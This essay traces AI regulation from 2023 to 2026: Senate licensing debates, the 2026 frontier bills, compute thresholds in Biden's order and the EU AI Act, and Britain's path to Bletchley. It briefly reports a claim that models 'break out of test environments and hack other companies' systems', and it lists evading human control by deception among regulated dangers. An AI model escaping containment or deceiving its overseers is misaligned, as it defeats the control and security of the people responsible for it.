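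Hawley, by contrast, feared a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as a $300 million investment for at least 10 per cent of the company. Even so, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as surprising how much of the hearing concerned existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

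### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Schumer forums

On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a law. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep it, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The framework also included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff and a right for people to sue over harm from AI, which Hawley had wanted in May.

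The subcommittee discussed the plan four days later at a hearing subtitled "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*). The witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Smith supported licensing, Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, and Hartzog warned Congress against half measures.

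The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the first of nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings between senators and invited guests. The heads of the largest technology companies came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Their agreement showed how acceptable regulation in general had become, but it was little evidence of support for licensing, since people who wanted very different rules could all agree. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. It left legislation to the committees and did not recommend a licence.

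### The regulatory-capture argument

Critics of licensing often argue that the idea serves the companies that proposed it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading AI companies would gain from licences.
2. The leading AI companies proposed licences.
3. Therefore licences would serve those companies and not the public.

The companies could gain because a licence application costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If the tests, lawyers and delay cost a hypothetical $20 million, a company with revenue of $2 billion would spend 1 per cent of it, while a start-up that had raised $20 million would spend all of it. Altman himself told Welch there was a real danger of rules that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

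His remedy was the threshold, which would put the burden on OpenAI, Google and a few others and exempt start-ups and most open-source developers. Bengio estimated that training a large model cost about $100 million, so a company that could build one would find a $20 million application expensive but not prohibitive. This reply is weaker for developers who publish their models. Bengio also pointed out that anyone can cheaply adapt a published model to a harmful purpose, and his immediate solution was for governments to stop companies from publishing more large models, which would help companies that keep theirs private.

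Altman proposed licences, but so did people with no AI company to protect. Tutt had made the case six years earlier, and Bengio and Russell made it in July. IBM, a far older and larger company than OpenAI, argued against a new agency. A critic could reply that IBM had no lead in chatbots to defend. But if a company's support and its opposition both count as evidence of self-interest, other evidence is needed to test whether self-interest explains its position.

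OpenAI's later conduct is one such test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the period when OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing and how far the politics have shifted since. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If licensing had been such a good way to keep out competitors, OpenAI would have had strong reason to keep asking for it. A simpler cynical explanation is that in 2023 the company risked little and gained goodwill by endorsing a law that Congress was unlikely to pass. Durbin called it historic that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them".

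Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Approval rules for medicines favour large drug companies, but they also keep dangerous drugs off the market. To reject licences on these grounds, a critic has to show that the loss of competition would outweigh the gain in safety, regardless of who thought of the idea.

Hawley's objection in May is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone's motives. He feared that the industry would gain influence over an agency after Congress created it. Marcus described a similar risk, that officials would appear to act but only keep out "the little players". Conflict-of-interest rules reduce this risk, as does a right to sue, which people can use even if the agency does nothing. Marcus thought lawsuits could not replace an agency, since they can take a decade or more. Even with these safeguards, the industry could capture a licensing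 agency, but this is also true of the FDA and every other regulator.

### No licence, and the bills of 2026

Congress did not pass the Blumenthal–Hawley framework or any other licensing law for AI models. In 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* said Congress had introduced "no shortage of AI bills" but enacted little. Defense One reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies that June not to impose licensing on AI products.

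The proposals became stronger over the rest of the year. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They drew it from a 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier (*Congress moves at tech pace*). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

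Several senators from the 2023 hearings were still pursuing AI legislation in 2026. Kennedy had a bill for an AI kill switch, Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

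By early December there were three serious bills on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Rule on release | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | The developer needs approval before release | Independent organisations |
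| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations |

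Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing regime. A company that needs a licence has to wait for officials to approve its model, even if they are slow or undecided. If officials only had a power to block, the company could go ahead unless they stopped it, so an overworked regulator would let models through by default.

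Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It covers models that a company uses only internally, which a licence for release could miss, and it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. In May 2023, Blumenthal and Booker both rejected a pause. Three years later, a draft with a Republican sponsor would let a regulator slow companies down, although most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

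The 2026 sponsors repeated some of the reasons senators gave in 2023. In September, Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cited warnings from experts and executives and said of social media, "We failed". In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer mentioned recent AI incidents before citing a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs began with the incidents, a reason no senator could have given in 2023. She said companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

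## Compute thresholds: from research papers to the 2023 executive order and the EU AI Act

Compute thresholds got much further than licensing. President Biden put one in an executive order five and a half months after Altman's Senate testimony, and six weeks later EU negotiators agreed on another. The idea came from specialists in AI policy, and parts of the order closely resemble a paper a group of them posted that July.

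### Why regulators count operations

A regulator who wants to cover only dangerous models can't know what a model can do until somebody has trained and tested it, and by then a thief may have copied it. Developers know the training compute earlier, because they plan large training runs carefully for financial and technical reasons. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed this early availability among the advantages of a compute threshold. It added that a threshold is simple and objective, and that a developer who can afford to cross it can probably afford to comply with the rules. It estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million or more for the compute alone.

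ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* cites a strong correlation between training compute and a model's performance, so models trained with more compute are more likely to have dangerous abilities. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), legislators use compute mainly because it easily, if imperfectly, identifies potentially dangerous systems before anyone has examined them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute's function as an "initial filter", after which models can be examined more closely.

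For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about four more. (Some models use only part of themselves for each token, in which case only the parameters in use count.)

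Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. To reach the US threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

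Anderljung and colleagues also described how a fixed threshold can fail. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so models below the threshold gradually become more dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A second developer could also take a published model just under the threshold and train it further. To address this, they suggested minimal rules on publishing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

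### What section 4.2 required

The reporting requirement is in section 4.2 of the executive order, which AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. It applies to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines mostly by what they can do. Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Lawyers could dispute whether a particular model fits this definition, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions, and it set numerical thresholds to use until then.

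| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

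The executive order's 10^23 figure is a lower threshold for biological models, which can be dangerous even when they are much smaller than chatbots. Some early readers misunderstood it, including David Vorick, who took it to be a separate limit for integer arithmetic in *Reactions to the Executive Order*.

The cluster threshold is a speed, whereas the other two are totals. A cluster running constantly at 10^20 operations per second would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. Under the cluster threshold, the government would therefore learn about any machine that could train a reportable model in about a month, even if its owner had not yet decided to train one.

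Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they guarded the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a system's flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for these tests, the reports had to include any testing the company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

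Section 4.2 required a company to report test results showing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the section did not require a licence or prevent the company from releasing the model.

The legal basis helps explain this. The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. A power to collect information plausibly includes a power to demand reports, but a general licensing system would have needed much clearer authority from Congress. The same section used a different law, on international economic emergencies, for a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

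The immediate effect on companies was small. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* found no released model that had used more than 10^26 operations, and noted that the companies most likely to train one had already promised the White House to test their models before deployment. It predicted that the precedent would matter more, since later governments could use the same legal framework to regulate more models. Samuel Hammond, another commentator quoted in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, had expected pressure for rules based only on how people use AI, and was pleasantly surprised that the order still included the threshold.

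### Where the text came from

American officials had been regulating computing hardware for a year before the 2023 executive order. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set speeds for processing and for exchanging data with other chips. It also defined a supercomputer by its theoretical maximum capacity within a given volume. The 2023 order similarly defined a cluster by theoretical maximum capacity, networking speed and location, and assigned the same department to collect the reports it required. The 2022 rules had not given officials a threshold for training runs.

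Ben Buchanan connects the chip controls with the research. He came to the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which quotes a description of him as "one of the key architects" of the controls. In 2020 he had published *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which describes machine learning as the product of algorithms, data and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of the three for a government to see and count.

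Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined how hardware affects the development and governance of machine learning. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* described how inspectors could check whether a developer had broken a rule on large training runs, partly by having chips save occasional snapshots of the model.

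Shavit and 23 others wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, posted on 6 July 2023, and thanked Hwang in the acknowledgements. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* calls it the main existing paper proposing regulation of frontier AI. At least seven of the 24 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and the lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The paper mentions 10^26 operations three times. A footnote describes this as perhaps more compute than had been used to train any model so far, citing a chart from Our World in Data. An appendix on legal definitions gives it as an example of a threshold above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. The appendix also suggests exempting models trained with less than "(say)" 10^26 operations, so that small companies and academics would know that the rules did not apply to them. Anderljung and colleagues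 said they had no definite recommendation. The figure was a round number just above the compute used for the largest models of the day, not a calculated point at which models become dangerous.

For that reason, the matching number is only moderate evidence that the order's drafters used the paper. Anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one might have chosen the same power of ten. The lists of dangerous capabilities are better evidence.

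| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons | Making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Producing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | No equivalent in the list |
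| Unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities | Powerful offensive cyber operations through automated discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

Three of the four items reappear in the same order, and the last has almost the same wording. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently. The match strongly suggests that the definition came from specialist work on frontier AI, but it doesn't show who added the phrase, which could have reached the White House through an intermediate document or an adviser who knew the paper.

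The executive order leaves out some of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed or considered. It has no formula to lower the threshold, and no licences. They had discussed licences for deployment and perhaps for development, though only for the highest-risk activities and not for the models of 2023. Their definition excludes narrow models, such as one built to design pathogens, because they thought more targeted rules would suit these better. The order's 10^23 threshold for biological models therefore probably came from somewhere else.

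The researchers' public warnings are a less likely source for the threshold's details. The pause letter made only a general request to track computing power, which somebody still had to turn into figures in gigabits and operations per second. The warnings may have made officials more willing to adopt a threshold, but that would not show who wrote it.

### RAND's part and Senator Cruz's letter

The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that has advised the US government on security for 75 years, helped with the order, though how much is in dispute. Its president, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and hired Buchanan while serving in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022.

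Ted Cruz of Texas, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Republican, set out most of the public dispute in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz regarded the order as a plan to control speech and protect large AI companies. He wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Cruz's summary, however, Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

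These accounts can be partly reconciled. Matheny's staff could have written drafts without him, and an organisation may call a document a recommendation while its recipient treats it as a draft. Even by RAND's own account, it contributed to the order before publication. It is uncertain how much of RAND's wording remained in the final text.

Cruz added his own argument that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), the testimony that RAND official Jeff Alstott gave to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Cruz did not list the six recommendations or name the provisions that match them. In a footnote, he only refers readers to the testimony and the order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, for comparison, so the letter doesn't show whether the claim is correct.

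Six matches would be more impressive if they were specific. A recommendation to study whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build will match several passages in section 4.4, whoever wrote them. A match is much more telling when a witness recommends something as specific as reports on clusters networked at over 100 gigabits per second. If, for illustration, each of six familiar recommendations had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in so broad an order anyway, independently of the others, all six would appear about a quarter of the time. If they were unusual and each had a 20 per cent chance, all six would appear by luck less than once in 10,000 cases.

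Even six very specific matches would not show that the testimony influenced the order. Alstott testified only 41 days before Biden signed it, and the White House had announced on 21 July that it was developing an order. By September, a witness familiar with the draft could have recommended what it already contained. Alstott may have been one. The U.S. Senate (2023) record gives his title as senior information scientist at RAND, the same title as the person in Cruz's summary of the Politico report. If he helped to draft section 4, his testimony would match it because he had worked on both. RAND would then have influenced the order, but the evidence for that would be the drafts. Both texts could also have drawn on earlier work, including *Frontier AI Regulation*.

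Some evidence suggests that RAND did not get everything its president, Matheny, wanted. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying, "I think we need a licensing regime", with controls on the compute used for models and security guarantees before deployment. The order contains reporting requirements instead. Either the White House did not want licences or its lawyers doubted that a president could impose them, and in both cases something other than RAND's preferences limited the order.

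Cruz was more accurate about RAND's funding, although he got one detail wrong. He said that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. The grant records support the total. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) lists a gift of $5.5 million in April, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists one of $10.5 million in October, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Biden signed the order in October, so the second gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting.

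He wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee the company. These ties could have made RAND's staff more sympathetic to Anthropic's views. They could equally exist because donors give to people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged.

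Cruz's theory that the order protected established companies fits section 4.2 poorly, because a rule that starts at about $100 million of compute burdens the richest developers and exempts nearly everyone else. Established companies might still have welcomed the rule as a first step towards stricter ones that would keep rivals out, but the order's text doesn't show whether any did.

### How the EU arrived at 10^25

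EU legislators took longer to settle on a compute threshold. The member governments' position of December 2022 had none, and neither did the European Parliament's version of June 2023, which put duties on all foundation models regardless of size. That autumn Spain, which chaired the governments' side of the talks, explored a tiered approach with heavier duties for the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators kept the tiers in the deal they announced on 9 December and set the threshold for the top tier at 10^25 operations.

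The EU negotiators were already discussing tiers before Biden signed his order, 40 days before their agreement, so they may not have taken the method from Washington. They also chose a threshold ten times lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, the EU's threshold covered the most capable model then on the market, while the American one covered only later models. At the prices Anderljung and colleagues used, a run at the EU's threshold would have cost about $10 million. Clark (2024) warned in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that, for developers in both the US and the EU, crossing their threshold would mean "a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

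The EU threshold also has a different legal effect. Under the final AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, and can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

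Developers of top-tier models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties go well beyond the reporting that Biden's order required, but they don't amount to licensing, because developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

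### What became of the thresholds

The American requirement lasted less than 15 months. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make leading developers report. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office. On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service.

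The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 addressed the problem of further training that Anderljung and colleagues had raised. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

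State laws kept the American threshold of 10^26 operations. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which defined frontier models partly by compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase and number as Biden's order. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

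Critics had already said the measure was becoming outdated. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* that people had proposed it in "good faith", but developers were doing more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute agreed that regulators should be nimble, but thought some opponents of the threshold were trying to avoid any regulation.

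Jernite's objection applies to the California law as well as to Biden's order. A model that was among the most capable of its day but was built with fewer than 10^26 operations would have been below the order's general threshold and would not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

Lowering the threshold by a formula, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed, would help. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need only about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later. A threshold that fell at the same rate would still cover it, while the EU's fixed threshold would only just cover it.

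The alternative is to test capabilities directly, as the Trump administration's June 2026 order does. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Such tests could identify a dangerous model that was trained with little compute. But developers may not know the criteria until the agency has made its decision, whereas they could work out before training whether Biden's threshold applied.

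## International AI bodies and the Bletchley Park summit

A licence or a compute threshold applies only in the country that adopts it, so many people who wanted rules for frontier models in 2023 also wanted an international body. Their proposals differed mainly in how much power governments would have to give up, ranging from inspectors who could stop a company from deploying a model to ministers who would meet about once a year and sign a statement.

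### Four kinds of international body

| Kind of body | Existing example | Main powers | Who proposed it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspecting systems, requiring audits, restricting deployment | Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues; UN Secretary-General António Guterres favoured the idea |
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assessing research and publishing reports | Guterres, Rishi Sunak |
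| Joint laboratory | CERN | Doing research, or building AI systems, under shared control | Gary Marcus, Ian Hogarth |
| Series of summits | G7 meetings | Agreeing declarations and collecting voluntary pledges | A House of Lords committee, Sunak |

An international inspectorate became the best-known proposal. At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman said that AI rules would need a global element and cited the IAEA as a precedent. Six days later, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described such a body in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The authority they proposed would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, limit how widely a company deployed them, and require audits. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects.

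They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries could then impose it. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to each country. They also suggested coordinating the leading developers through either a joint project set up by major governments or an agreed limit on how much frontier capabilities could grow each year.

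Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, member countries without nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The agency can report a country that cheats, ultimately to the UN Security Council, but can't punish it. Quartz pointed out that North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that budget cuts had since made it hard to keep up with inspections. AI would be harder to police in one respect, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, while uranium is difficult to make and impossible to copy. Inspectors would therefore have their best chance before and during training, while a developer still needs a large computing cluster.

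In October 2023, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak proposed a panel for AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Such a panel would have no inspectors. The IPCC's scientists assess published research, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings later.

Hogarth's proposal for a joint laboratory was more drastic than Marcus's. Marcus told senators in May that the world might need a neutral, international organization like CERN, but devoted to AI safety. Hogarth's "Island" would be the only place where anyone could legally build the most powerful AI systems. Conjecture, a London AI company, urged the British government to work towards a "CERN for AI" similar to Hogarth's. Governments could create Marcus's laboratory just by funding it, but Hogarth's would also require a ban on building such systems elsewhere,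 and probably an inspectorate to enforce it.

Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2018, long before ChatGPT, the House of Lords committee on AI suggested that the government hold a London summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The committee had discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane".

On 12 June 2023, less than two weeks after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the alarm over AI was loudest among its developers, and he repeated their comparison with nuclear war. He said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which Britain chaired, he named the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency and the IPCC as possible models.

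### Britain's white paper and the ten weeks after it

The British government stated its policy on frontier models both before and after most of the public warnings, which makes its case unusually useful for separating causes. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came out on 29 March, four months after ChatGPT and 15 days after GPT-4. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, with no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models", because doing so could stifle innovation and put people off using AI.

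Officials had thought about the subject more than that sentence suggests. They planned a central team to monitor risks, including improbable but severe ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". They also suggested measuring the compute used to train large language models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size, and asked the public for its views. Seven months later, Biden's executive order introduced a reporting requirement of this kind. The white paper came out the day Fortune reported on the pause letter, so British officials almost certainly didn't get either idea from the letter.

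The AI Council, an expert committee that advised the government, had also privately called in December 2022 for rapid action to work out what foundation models meant for policy. It wanted AI to increase wellbeing across the country and Britain to lead internationally in a strategically important field.

The government's main practical step was to set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose original purpose was largely economic. As science secretary, Donelan (2023) told Parliament in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that the taskforce would choose investments "to ensure the UK builds its capability". The government then gave it £100 million for national capability and wide adoption, though ministers also wanted the models to be safe and reliable.

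On 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Sunak defended the white paper's "agile" approach, but added that AI safety would increasingly be an international matter and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. Two days later he met Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company, and talked about growth and Britain's strengths in technology (UK government, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*, 2023).

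Time's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the first meeting, citing two people who knew about it. After small talk about the economy, Sunak reportedly surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This sounds like the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, since the organisers must already have been collecting signatures, or the sources, speaking long afterwards, may have combined two memories. Either way, the story isn't evidence that the published statement changed his mind.

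It is also unclear whose idea the summit was. In Ritchie and colleagues' history, the three executives argued that Britain could lead a summit, but in Time's account, Sunak invited them to one that Britain was already planning. He announced it in early June, just before he visited President Biden. According to the news digest Improve the News, he reportedly also planned to propose a global AI watchdog, modelled on the IAEA and based in London, but no such watchdog followed.

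On 12 June, Sunak gave his reasons at a technology conference in London. He said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and that leading on AI therefore meant leading on AI safety. He also announced that the three companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models. Later that month the government chose Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, to lead the taskforce. It shifted towards safety and became the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to Time, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, had helped to design the taskforce.

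The change annoyed some people who had taken the white paper seriously. Sanchez-Graells complained in *What's the rush* that the taskforce was getting money and practical power while the regulators meant to apply the white paper's principles remained short of resources.

| | White paper, 29 March 2023 | Position by 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New law for frontier models | Premature | Still too early |
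| Purpose of the taskforce | Building national capability and encouraging adoption | Testing models for dangers |
| Extreme risks | One of many subjects for monitoring | Main subject of an international summit |

Britain therefore changed its priorities, its spending and its diplomacy within a few months, but hardly changed its position on legislation.

### Was ChatGPT enough on its own?

The white paper is about the closest thing in the public record to a government's response to ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT was already in wide use, but most of the well-known warnings about AI had not yet appeared, and the British government decided to wait. Ten weeks later it was organising a summit on AI safety. This suggests that ChatGPT was not enough on its own to prompt the summit and that something in those ten weeks mattered.

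One objection is that the white paper came too early to show what ministers thought of the new models. Departments usually spend months agreeing such a document, and the government had promised this one for 2022. Departments had only 15 days to take account of GPT-4. Tech Monitor reported complaints, including from the Ada Lovelace Institute, that the paper barely dealt with generative AI and other general-purpose systems, although it did have a short section on foundation models. Much of the policy could have been settled before ministers understood how capable the models were. If so, GPT-4 and a few more weeks of thought might have changed their minds without any open letter.

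This is a good objection to the argument from dates, but it doesn't explain as well why Sunak chose the subject he did. Few people would have concluded from trying a chatbot that governments should test models for biological weapons or loss of control. Someone had to make that case, and between March and June its most prominent advocates were the signatories of the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton and the three executives. Only the executives are known to have attended the meeting on 24 May. The British dates are therefore better evidence for the influence of warnings in general than for that of independent scientists.

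A second objection is that Britain wanted a diplomatic role after Brexit and would have used any suitable subject to get one. There is plenty of evidence for the ambition. The white paper described a chance to "lead the global conversation" on foundation models, and the Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain to plan for ten times as much new computing capacity to become a global leader. A summit would bring prestige without requiring a law that might drive companies away. But British influence was limited. Sunak had sought Biden's backing to host the event, which BNN Bloomberg (2023) took as a sign that Britain was the junior partner.

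But Britain already had this ambition in 2018, when the Lords committee proposed a summit and none followed. The ambition therefore can't explain why a summit took place in 2023, or why it was about catastrophic risks instead of ethics. It explains much better why Britain responded with a summit instead of legislation.

Some people noticed the change at the time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, told the government in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* that a lot had happened since March, and listed "heightened concern around societal-scale risks" among the major developments. CLTR works on extreme risks, so it had an interest in saying so.

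All three probably mattered. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI urgent enough for a prime minister's attention, the wish for a global role made a summit attractive, and the warnings made catastrophic risk its subject. GPT-4 and the warnings arrived within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much of the urgency came from each.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported on 19 October that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" in preparation for the summit. A week later, in a speech at the Royal Society, he said that only the companies that built frontier models were testing them, and that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He announced an AI Safety Institute to do independent tests.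 He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood.

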